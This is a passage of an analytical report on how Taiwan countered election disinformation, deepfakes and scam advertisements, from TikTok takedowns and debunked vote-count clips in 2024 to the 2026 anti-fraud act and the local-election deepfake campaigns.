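TikTok (2023) announced an election guide produced with MyGoPen and dedicated channels for the election commission and the National Police Agency to report videos. These reports did not depend on Article 47-3. Officials could flag anything that might break election law or TikTok's own rules, and TikTok decided how to respond.

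TVBS News' *Taiwan's CEC battles misinformation on TikTok* (2024) reported that by 22 January, nine days after the election, the commission had used its channel to send TikTok 105 complaints, 10 before the vote and 95 after. TikTok had removed 54 of the items by ten o'clock that morning, and the Taipei Times (2024) reported that the platform was still looking into the other 51.

TikTok's *2024 Taiwan Election Insights* (2024) gives a higher figure of 82 videos removed with the commission's help, but it covers the period up to 24 January, so the two counts may be compatible. The company also reported removing 478 videos under its election-integrity rules in the three months to 14 January. It is hard to judge how well the rules worked without knowing how many violations TikTok missed. TikTok also took down 21 accounts, run from Taiwan, that covertly promoted pro-China views and had 4,022 followers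 between them.

Moda's role was small, largely by design, because Tang left the judging of content to others. In the ministry's *Conversation with Yale University delegation*, Tang described the government's main work as prebunking, but both examples, the deepfake of Tang and a campaign about vaccines, predated the ministry. In a conversation with the Global Taiwan Institute, published by the ministry, Tang also credited identity checks for political advertisers on Facebook, but the agreement on those checks dated from 2019.

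During the campaign, the ministry contributed most clearly to cybersecurity. Tang told the Yale visitors that attempts to flood websites with traffic had risen to over 33 times the number in the same quarter a year earlier, and that the defenses had held. Official sites had failed during Pelosi's visit, and the fact-checkers needed them to compare vote totals, so the defenses also helped fact-checking indirectly.

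The election act gave every ministry another reason to avoid rebutting false claims about candidates. During the 28-day campaign period, government agencies may not take part in any activity connected with campaign publicity, and an agency head who breaks the rule risks up to three years in prison. A ministry that rebutted a lie about Lai, the governing party's candidate, could easily have appeared to be campaigning for him.

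### The rumors about the count

Rumors of a rigged vote had circulated for weeks before polling day. Li (2024), in *Dissecting the false claims of electoral fraud*, found that nearly half of the rumors the Taiwan FactCheck Center debunked in that period repeated stories from earlier elections, such as claims about special ink and ballot boxes with secret openings. The wave of videos that began during the count was new in 2024. In one, a poll worker takes a stack of ballots out of a large black bag. In another, a woman recording votes enters one in the wrong candidate's column. The clips spread mainly on TikTok and YouTube, often among young supporters of Ko, and then to LINE and Facebook. A compilation drew millions of viewers.

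Taiwan's way of counting made such clips easy to film and easy to check. People vote in person on paper ballots, and when voting ends each polling station becomes a counting station. Staff hold up every ballot and call out the vote while anyone who wants to can watch. They post the result at the door and give a signed copy to the parties. To check a clip, the center's staff worked out which station it showed, interviewed the people who had worked there, and compared the station's records with television footage and the commission's figures.

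Most of the clips showed real events. Klepper and Wu (2024) reported for the Associated Press, in *How Taiwan preserved election integrity by fighting back against disinformation*, that MyGoPen found voters had noticed the woman's mistake and staff had quickly corrected it. At a station in Hsinchu, officials did add 100 votes too many for two candidates, but observers caught the error immediately and the final count matched the official result, according to Radio Free Asia's *Media Watch*. The videos typically stopped before the correction. The center also found one TikTok video in which somebody had spliced together separate moments of a count to make it look as if staff were adding votes.

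TVBS News' *Taiwan's CEC fights back against election fraud rumors* (2024) reported that the election commission held a press conference on Monday 15 January and had asked prosecutors and investigators to look into the rumors by Wednesday. The commission referred 25 cases. Radio Free Asia described them as possible voter fraud, but Ma and Moon's *Taiwan Officials Refute Accusations of Election Fraud* says they concerned people who had alleged fraud. Ma and Moon's account fits the commission's request better.

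YouTubers probably reached the doubters more directly. Froggy Chiu, who had more than 600,000 subscribers, explained on his channel how the count works. Alisasa, an influencer who had spread the fraud clips to her young followers, deleted her posts after the center's checks and apologized for her "bad choice of words" (Taipei Times, 2024). A count of videos about fraud can mislead because some refute the claims. *Understanding Voter Fraud Misinformation Videos on YouTube during Taiwan 2024 Election* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) found that accounts aligned with the DPP produced the most videos on the subject, and that channels linked to the party often refuted the claims.

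Tang's accounts of this episode don't quite match the record. In the Yale conversation, Tang said that the TikTok video about miscounting had not gone viral at all, which is hard to reconcile with its millions of views. In a later conversation on archive.tw, Tang called it a "deepfake video" that "inevitably came right after the tallying." Li and Klepper and Wu both describe real footage that people had cut short or misrepresented, and Li adds the one spliced video, which was a cheapfake. Neither account describes a deepfake. Tang also said that all three party leaders quickly ruled out fraud. Ko did so on 17 January, but the day before he had written on Facebook that his party had videos of ballot-box tampering and vote theft. A week later, legislators from his party argued for stricter counting procedures by showing clips that fact-checkers had already debunked.

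Most of these videos were misleading clips of genuine footage, so even a perfect deepfake detector would have passed them. Article 47-3 did not apply to the videos either, because they showed poll workers and appeared after the period it covers had ended. Fuller records of the same events exposed them as misleading.

Tang's claim about that record is more plausible. Tang said that influencers from all three camps filmed the count, so voters could get the whole story from someone on their own side, and that without this scrutiny voters could easily have believed the fake. But the fact-checkers relied at least as much on the paper records and on staff who were present. The rumors had also come from citizens' footage. Before the vote, opposition parties had urged supporters to "take care of your own votes" by watching the count, and many of the misleading clips seem to have come from people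 doing this.

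## What the research found and how policy changed after the vote

Tang has made strong claims for Taiwan's defenses. In a March 2024 conversation published by the Ministry of Digital Affairs, Tang told the Stanford students that deepfakes had mostly had no effect before the election and that nobody had believed them. In a later conversation on archive.tw, Tang said that the attacks, including the accusations of vote-rigging, had "all backfired," and noted that Lai had won more than 40 percent of the vote, better than the polls predicted.

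The result is poor evidence for a backlash. Most of the viral fraud videos appeared during the count, after voting had ended, so they could not have affected Lai's vote. Candidates also beat their polls for ordinary reasons, such as when most undecided voters choose the same candidate.

To show that deepfakes had no effect, researchers would need to know who saw them, who believed them, and how those people voted compared with similar people who had not seen them. A survey that questioned the same voters before and after a deepfake circulated would come close to providing this, but nobody seems to have published one.

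If the effect was close to zero, attackers may have made few convincing deepfakes, or Taiwan's defenses may have limited the effect of the ones they made. Most voters may also have already decided, so that a fake about Lai mainly reached people who would never have voted for him. Tang's approach deserves credit only if the defenses were the reason. If attackers made few good fakes, deepfakes could have a larger effect in the next election.

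The new takedown procedure for deepfakes of candidates had probably removed nothing by May 2026. Lin (2026) reports in *Taiwan's Election Needs a Deepfake Law That Works* that the election commission, which gets a copy of every removal request, had received none by then. The criminal penalties may still have deterred people in Taiwan from making fakes.

### What the defenders saw

For *Generative Propaganda*, Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) interviewed 35 people in Taiwan between 20 December 2023 and 19 January 2024, a period that covered the end of the campaign and the rumors about the count. They started with fact-checkers, civic technologists, researchers and journalists, whose contacts led them to people in national security, cybersecurity and private companies. In June 2024 they interviewed 37 people in India, including influencers and political consultants who made AI content themselves.

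In both countries, people had expected deepfakes of candidates but had seen few compared with other uses of AI. The Taiwanese interviewees worried more about what the researchers call distortion, which means amplifying some stories and drawing attention away from others. Tang, one of the interviewees, compared it to a denial-of-service attack, the kind that had blocked government websites during Pelosi's visit. A flood of posts can similarly crowd out debate, even if none of them is false.

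One technique for this is "AIPasta." The name comes from "copypasta," internet slang for text that people repeatedly copy and paste. If a thousand accounts post the same sentence, anyone can find them by searching for it. With AIPasta, a language model rewords the sentence for each account, so the posts look like the opinions of a thousand independent people. Daepp and colleagues report flurries of AIPasta after the mistranslated missile alert, and they also apply the term to the YouTube videos with AI news presenters. They cite experiments in which people were more likely to mistake AIPasta than identical posts for a real consensus.

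Taiwan writes Chinese in traditional characters and mainland China in simplified ones. Fact-checkers used to spot foreign operations by their mistakes in converting between the two, but AI also hides these mistakes. Ethan Tu, the founder of Taiwan AI Labs, had to look for other signs. He noticed accounts arguing on PTT and in English in the United States at the same time, which he thought real Taiwanese users could not have done so quickly and so well.

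Daepp and colleagues attribute the scarcity of political deepfakes mainly to social consequences, since an influencer or campaign consultant can lose their reputation and face prosecution. Some fakes are also implausible in context. Eve Chiu, who heads the Taiwan FactCheck Center, said that if an American politician had really endorsed a Taiwanese party, major news organizations worldwide would have covered it.

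This explanation works better for local creators than for foreign operators, who can abandon an account and ignore Taiwanese courts. It also rests mostly on the Indian interviews, because the researchers did not interview any creators in Taiwan. The study cannot settle how voters reacted, because most interviewees were experts and at least one, Tang, had a stake in the answer. If a deepfake fooled a family chat group and nobody reported it, these interviewees would probably not have heard of it.

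### What people were forwarding

*US-skepticism and transnational conspiracy in the 2024 Taiwanese presidential election*, an article in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review, draws on messages that LINE users had submitted to Cofacts, 911,510 Facebook posts, and about two million posts and comments from PTT. Cofacts volunteers had labeled 47 percent of some 140,000 submissions as rumors. The researchers used a language model to sort the misinformation into 34 topics and ranked the topics by their overlap with the word "elections."

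Attacks on the DPP ranked first, with 2,371 messages, but far more messages, 10,826, were about relations between Taiwan, the United States and China. Just over half of the narratives about the United States portrayed it as a declining country that could no longer keep its commitments. One message claimed the US had caused inflation and depressed wages in Taiwan by printing four trillion dollars and buying stocks around the world. Only 27.8 percent of the narratives mentioned a political party. The researchers think such messages may still affect elections indirectly, because Taiwan's parties differ over how far to rely on Washington.

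On PTT, the researchers found a group of accounts that kept commenting on the same posts and became much more active at exactly 10 a.m. Comments from US internet addresses peaked at the same time of day as those from Taiwan. The researchers suspect that people using virtual private networks, which hide a user's location, were coordinating. That is a reasonable inference, but it doesn't identify the organizers.

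Misinformation was most common in groups that lean toward the Kuomintang or identify strongly with the Republic of China, Taiwan's formal name. This fits the idea that voters had already decided, since few members of such groups were likely to vote for Lai. But a rumor can also persuade a lukewarm supporter to turn out, and the study counted posts without measuring belief or votes. The Cofacts data are also biased because people submit messages they already doubt, so the most convincing rumors may be missing.

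The shortage of deceptive deepfakes is therefore the best-supported reason for a small effect. The evidence that the government's warnings worked is much weaker.

### From speech to advertising

Before the election, critics had complained that agencies answered fact-checkers slowly and that police charged people under a loosely worded law against rumors. The cabinet had responded to the first complaint by publishing more data. On speech, Tang's approach was to regulate paid promotion and leave ordinary posts alone, without changing the wording of the rumor law. Tang told the Stanford students that the planned rules would not cover PTT or Wikipedia, because neither sells advertisers a larger audience. Tang worried most that identity checks would harm whistleblowers and other anonymous speakers, so the ministry was developing a digital wallet that would let people prove they were real without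 revealing who they were.

On 23 March 2024, moda held an online citizens' assembly on AI and information integrity with National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University and Stanford's Center for Deliberative Democracy. The ministry's *Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* gives the official figures. The organizers sent 200,000 text messages from the number 111 to random phone numbers and received 1,760 valid replies. In the end, 447 people attended both sessions, a figure Tang sometimes rounds to 450, and the survey results cover 436 of them.

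The 447 participants were a broad group but not fully representative of Taiwan's population, although Tang has described them as statistically representative. The organizers matched them to the population by sex, age and place of residence, but fewer than one in a hundred of the people they texted had replied. The organizers also recruited some digital professionals separately. About 88 percent of the participants had a college education, and 93 percent needed a computer or the internet for work, compared with 54 percent of Taiwan's workforce.

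After the discussions, 85 percent agreed that large platforms should bear the main responsibility for information integrity, and 86 percent said the same of the government, so many people must have agreed with both. Almost 90 percent wanted platforms to make users label AI-generated content. Support for most of the proposals fell slightly during the day but stayed high. Support for forcing platforms to disclose their algorithms fell the most, by 27.5 points to 55.6 percent. That suggests people were weighing the arguments and not just approving the organizers' proposals.

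Tang has said that the assembly also discussed mandatory digital signatures, liability for investment scams and slowing TikTok's traffic if the company refused to accept liability. These ideas may have come up in the groups, but the published survey results do not include a question about any of them. Tang was already planning the signature rule before the assembly met, so the participants may have strengthened the case for the law but do not seem to have originated it.

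### The 2024 anti-fraud act

The cabinet approved an anti-fraud package on 9 May, according to Focus Taiwan's *Cabinet proposes making major online platforms liable for fraudulent content* (2024). In July the legislature passed the Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act, which covers large advertising platforms, and most of it took effect on 31 July 2024. Tang had suggested applying the rules to platforms that reach perhaps 10 percent of Taiwanese people, but the ministry set the threshold at 5 percent and also considers the risk of scam advertisements. The ministry designated Google, Meta, TikTok and LINE's owner, LY Corporation, PPC Land reported. It asked them to name a legal representative in Taiwan by 31 October, according to Global Compliance News (2024).

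Tang had wanted every advertiser to use a digital signature from the government or a government-approved issuer. The act, as published in the Presidential Office Gazette, requires platforms to verify both the advertiser and whoever is paying, but a digital signature is only one way to do so. Alongside a copy of an identity document, the ministry's verification rules allow eight kinds of remote check, including a one-time password, a bank account match, or a live video of the person holding the document. Platforms can also check documents in person.

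The ministry's rules depart from Tang's plan by not requiring the signature, which Tang thought was the only dependable proof. Tang had warned the Stanford students that fraudsters could easily get past passport photos and even video checks. The rules do require safeguards against prerecorded and simulated video.

The duty to remove scams is closer to what Tang proposed. A platform that knows an advertisement is a scam must remove or restrict it, even if the authorities have not told it to. If they have, it must act by their deadline, which the ministry proposed to set at 24 hours, according to the Taipei Times. It must also give police the advertiser's details. A platform that breaks these rules shares liability with the advertiser for the losses of people who believed the advertisement. Advertisements must also show who paid for them and disclose any deepfake or AI-generated image of a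 person.

A platform that ignores a removal notice can be fined between NT$500,000 and NT$10 million, or up to NT$100 million (roughly US$3 million) in serious cases. The fine for failing to verify an advertiser is lower, up to NT$25 million in serious cases. If a platform seriously and repeatedly breaks the removal rules, the ministry can convene experts and order internet providers to slow its traffic, and later to block it. Tang later described throttling as a measure the government had already put into effect, but the act as published left its starting date to the cabinet.

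The legal scholar Lo Cheng-chung welcomes the act as a milestone in platform regulation but argues that Taiwan's rules on foreign disinformation lag behind. Lo says the Anti-Infiltration Act still doesn't clearly cover hostile foreign forces that use local agents to place political advertisements or spread false claims. That weakens Tang's answer to Elliot Stewart, since tracing content to a paid influencer is of little use unless a law clearly prohibits what the influencer did.

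### Did the scam advertisements disappear?

In May 2024 moda opened a mailbox for public figures to report fake advertisements that used their faces. By the end of August, 44 had joined, and some said the problem was starting to come under control, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *數發部與Google、LINE及Meta公私協力 強化網路防詐措施* (2024). In the conversation, apparently from 2025, in which Tang said the attacks had backfired, Tang also said that there had been "no deepfake scams anymore on social media in Taiwan" that year.

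In February 2025, an opinion article in the Taipei Times described scam advertisements that were still luring people into investment chat rooms, and warned that fraudsters could hide behind overseas shell companies. In May, the ministry fined Meta NT$500,000 for each of two Facebook advertisements that did not properly disclose who was behind them (*有關Meta所營Facebook平臺涉及廣告資訊揭露不全 數位發展部依法裁處*, 2025).

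In September 2026 the Ministry of Digital Affairs, which Tang had left in 2024, published figures from the four platforms. Meta had removed 10.9 million scam advertisements in Taiwan between March 2024 and mid-July 2026, or more than 12,000 a day. LINE had acted against 142,006 accounts since November 2024. In the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, TikTok had removed 45,063 scam advertisements after reports from the authorities. Google gave only worldwide totals.

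Meta's total doesn't show how many of the advertisements used deepfakes, or how many people saw them before they were removed. A high number could mean that Meta was catching more scams, that scammers were trying more often, or both. TikTok's figure fits Tang's claim less well, because the authorities could only report advertisements that had already appeared. The ministry was still warning that fraudsters used AI to mass-produce content and impersonate people. Deepfake scams may well have become rarer, but nothing suggests that they disappeared. The ministry could measure how common they are by regularly sampling the advertisements that ordinary users see.

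The ministry's priorities for 2026 also rely more on inspecting content than Tang's original plan did. The ministry wants platforms to use AI to detect suspicious advertisements, to keep better blacklists, and to warn users about risky messages and links.

### The 2026 local elections

Taiwan voted for mayors and county chiefs on 28 November 2026. AsiaOne's *Taiwan votes in local elections as China sends warplanes, lambastes Taipei candidate* (2026) reported that local issues dominated the campaign. But China sent warplanes around the island, and its state media repeatedly attacked Puma Shen, the DPP's candidate for mayor of Taipei.

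Shen was also the target of the campaign's best-known deepfake, a video that appeared to show him taking drugs. Radio Free Asia's *台北市长选举热战 查核组织揭AI深伪影片* (2026) reported that fact-checkers had established it was fake. Shen denied the allegation and took legal action.

The video belonged to a much larger campaign. BBC Verify and the Taiwanese news outlet The Reporter found more than 500 fake videos from a network with links to China, according to Hung Sheng-fei (2026), in *九合一選舉倒數！BBC、《報導者》揭中國利用AI深偽技術介選台灣*. Some made false claims, for example that President Lai held a US green card and would abandon Taiwan in a war. Others mocked him by showing him in a McDonald's uniform or children's clothes. The videos had drawn tens of millions of views since May 2025, more than half of them in the four months before the vote. Evidence for the link included accounts connected to a Chinese company, simplified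 characters in posts by supposedly Taiwanese users, and activity concentrated in office hours.

These numbers make it hard to argue that Taiwan's early warnings had discouraged anyone from making political deepfakes, although view counts don't measure votes and one person can account for many views. The government reported nearly 2,700 accounts to Meta, which removed them all, according to SETN's *數千萬觀看！AI深偽片狂攻賴清德、沈伯洋 BBC找到背後「真正兇手」* (2026).

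Text operations had changed too. Jao (2026), in *China's Disinformation Operations in Taiwan Are Changing with AI*, describes a content-farm post that included part of an AI prompt, an instruction to rewrite an article in traditional characters for Taiwanese readers. Someone deleted the line within two minutes, but researchers found it in the post's editing history. Webindia123's *US report flags China's use of AI personas in Taiwan's local elections* (2026) relays a New York Times report, based on research at Vanderbilt University, that China was using AI-generated social media personas to promote its views.

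Jao also describes how Meta removed a Chinese network that had posed as ordinary advertisers and spent about $15,000 on ads. If any of those ads ran after Taiwan's verification rules took effect, the people behind them had either passed the checks or evaded them.

Chew (2026) reports in *Tackling doubt and distrust* that by 16 November police had handled 251 cases of election disinformation and referred 145 of them, involving 193 Taiwanese suspects, for further investigation. Smears against candidates or their associates were the most common type, but police also saw invented opinion polls and impersonations of government agencies. Kuo Shih-chieh, a deputy head of the National Police Agency, said it was hard to tell whether the material came from China because its creators hid their locations. The number of suspects therefore reflects whom the police could identify more than who was responsible.

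Chen Fang-yu, a political scientist quoted by Chew, described fan pages about sports or movies that appear about six months before an election and later slip in political posts. Advertiser checks would not cover such pages unless their owners paid for promotion.

The deepfake procedure for local elections has the same limits as the presidential one on who can use it and when. Lin partly blames those limits for its disuse. Lin also objects that the law sets no clear standard for when a fake is convincing enough to count and leaves that judgment to the police.

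A dispute in July 2026 showed why that judgment is difficult. Wei Chun-yu, a satirist and former Kuomintang official, published a video about contaminated cooking oil in which a voice like Lai's said it was benzopyrene, a substance that causes cancer. Wei said police came to his home within two days and asked whether he would take the video down. The police said they had only been checking facts and had never asked him to remove it. The Kuomintang accused the government of attempted censorship, and the Presidential Office replied that the law protects parody but not the use of someone's voice without permission.

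Lai was not a candidate, so the election procedure did not apply, but the Interior Ministry said the video might break laws on forgery, defamation and personal data. Daepp and colleagues would probably call it a "deep roast," their term for mockery that is obviously artificial, because few listeners would believe the president had called himself a carcinogen. The Presidential Office's argument would justify restricting such a video even if it fooled nobody.
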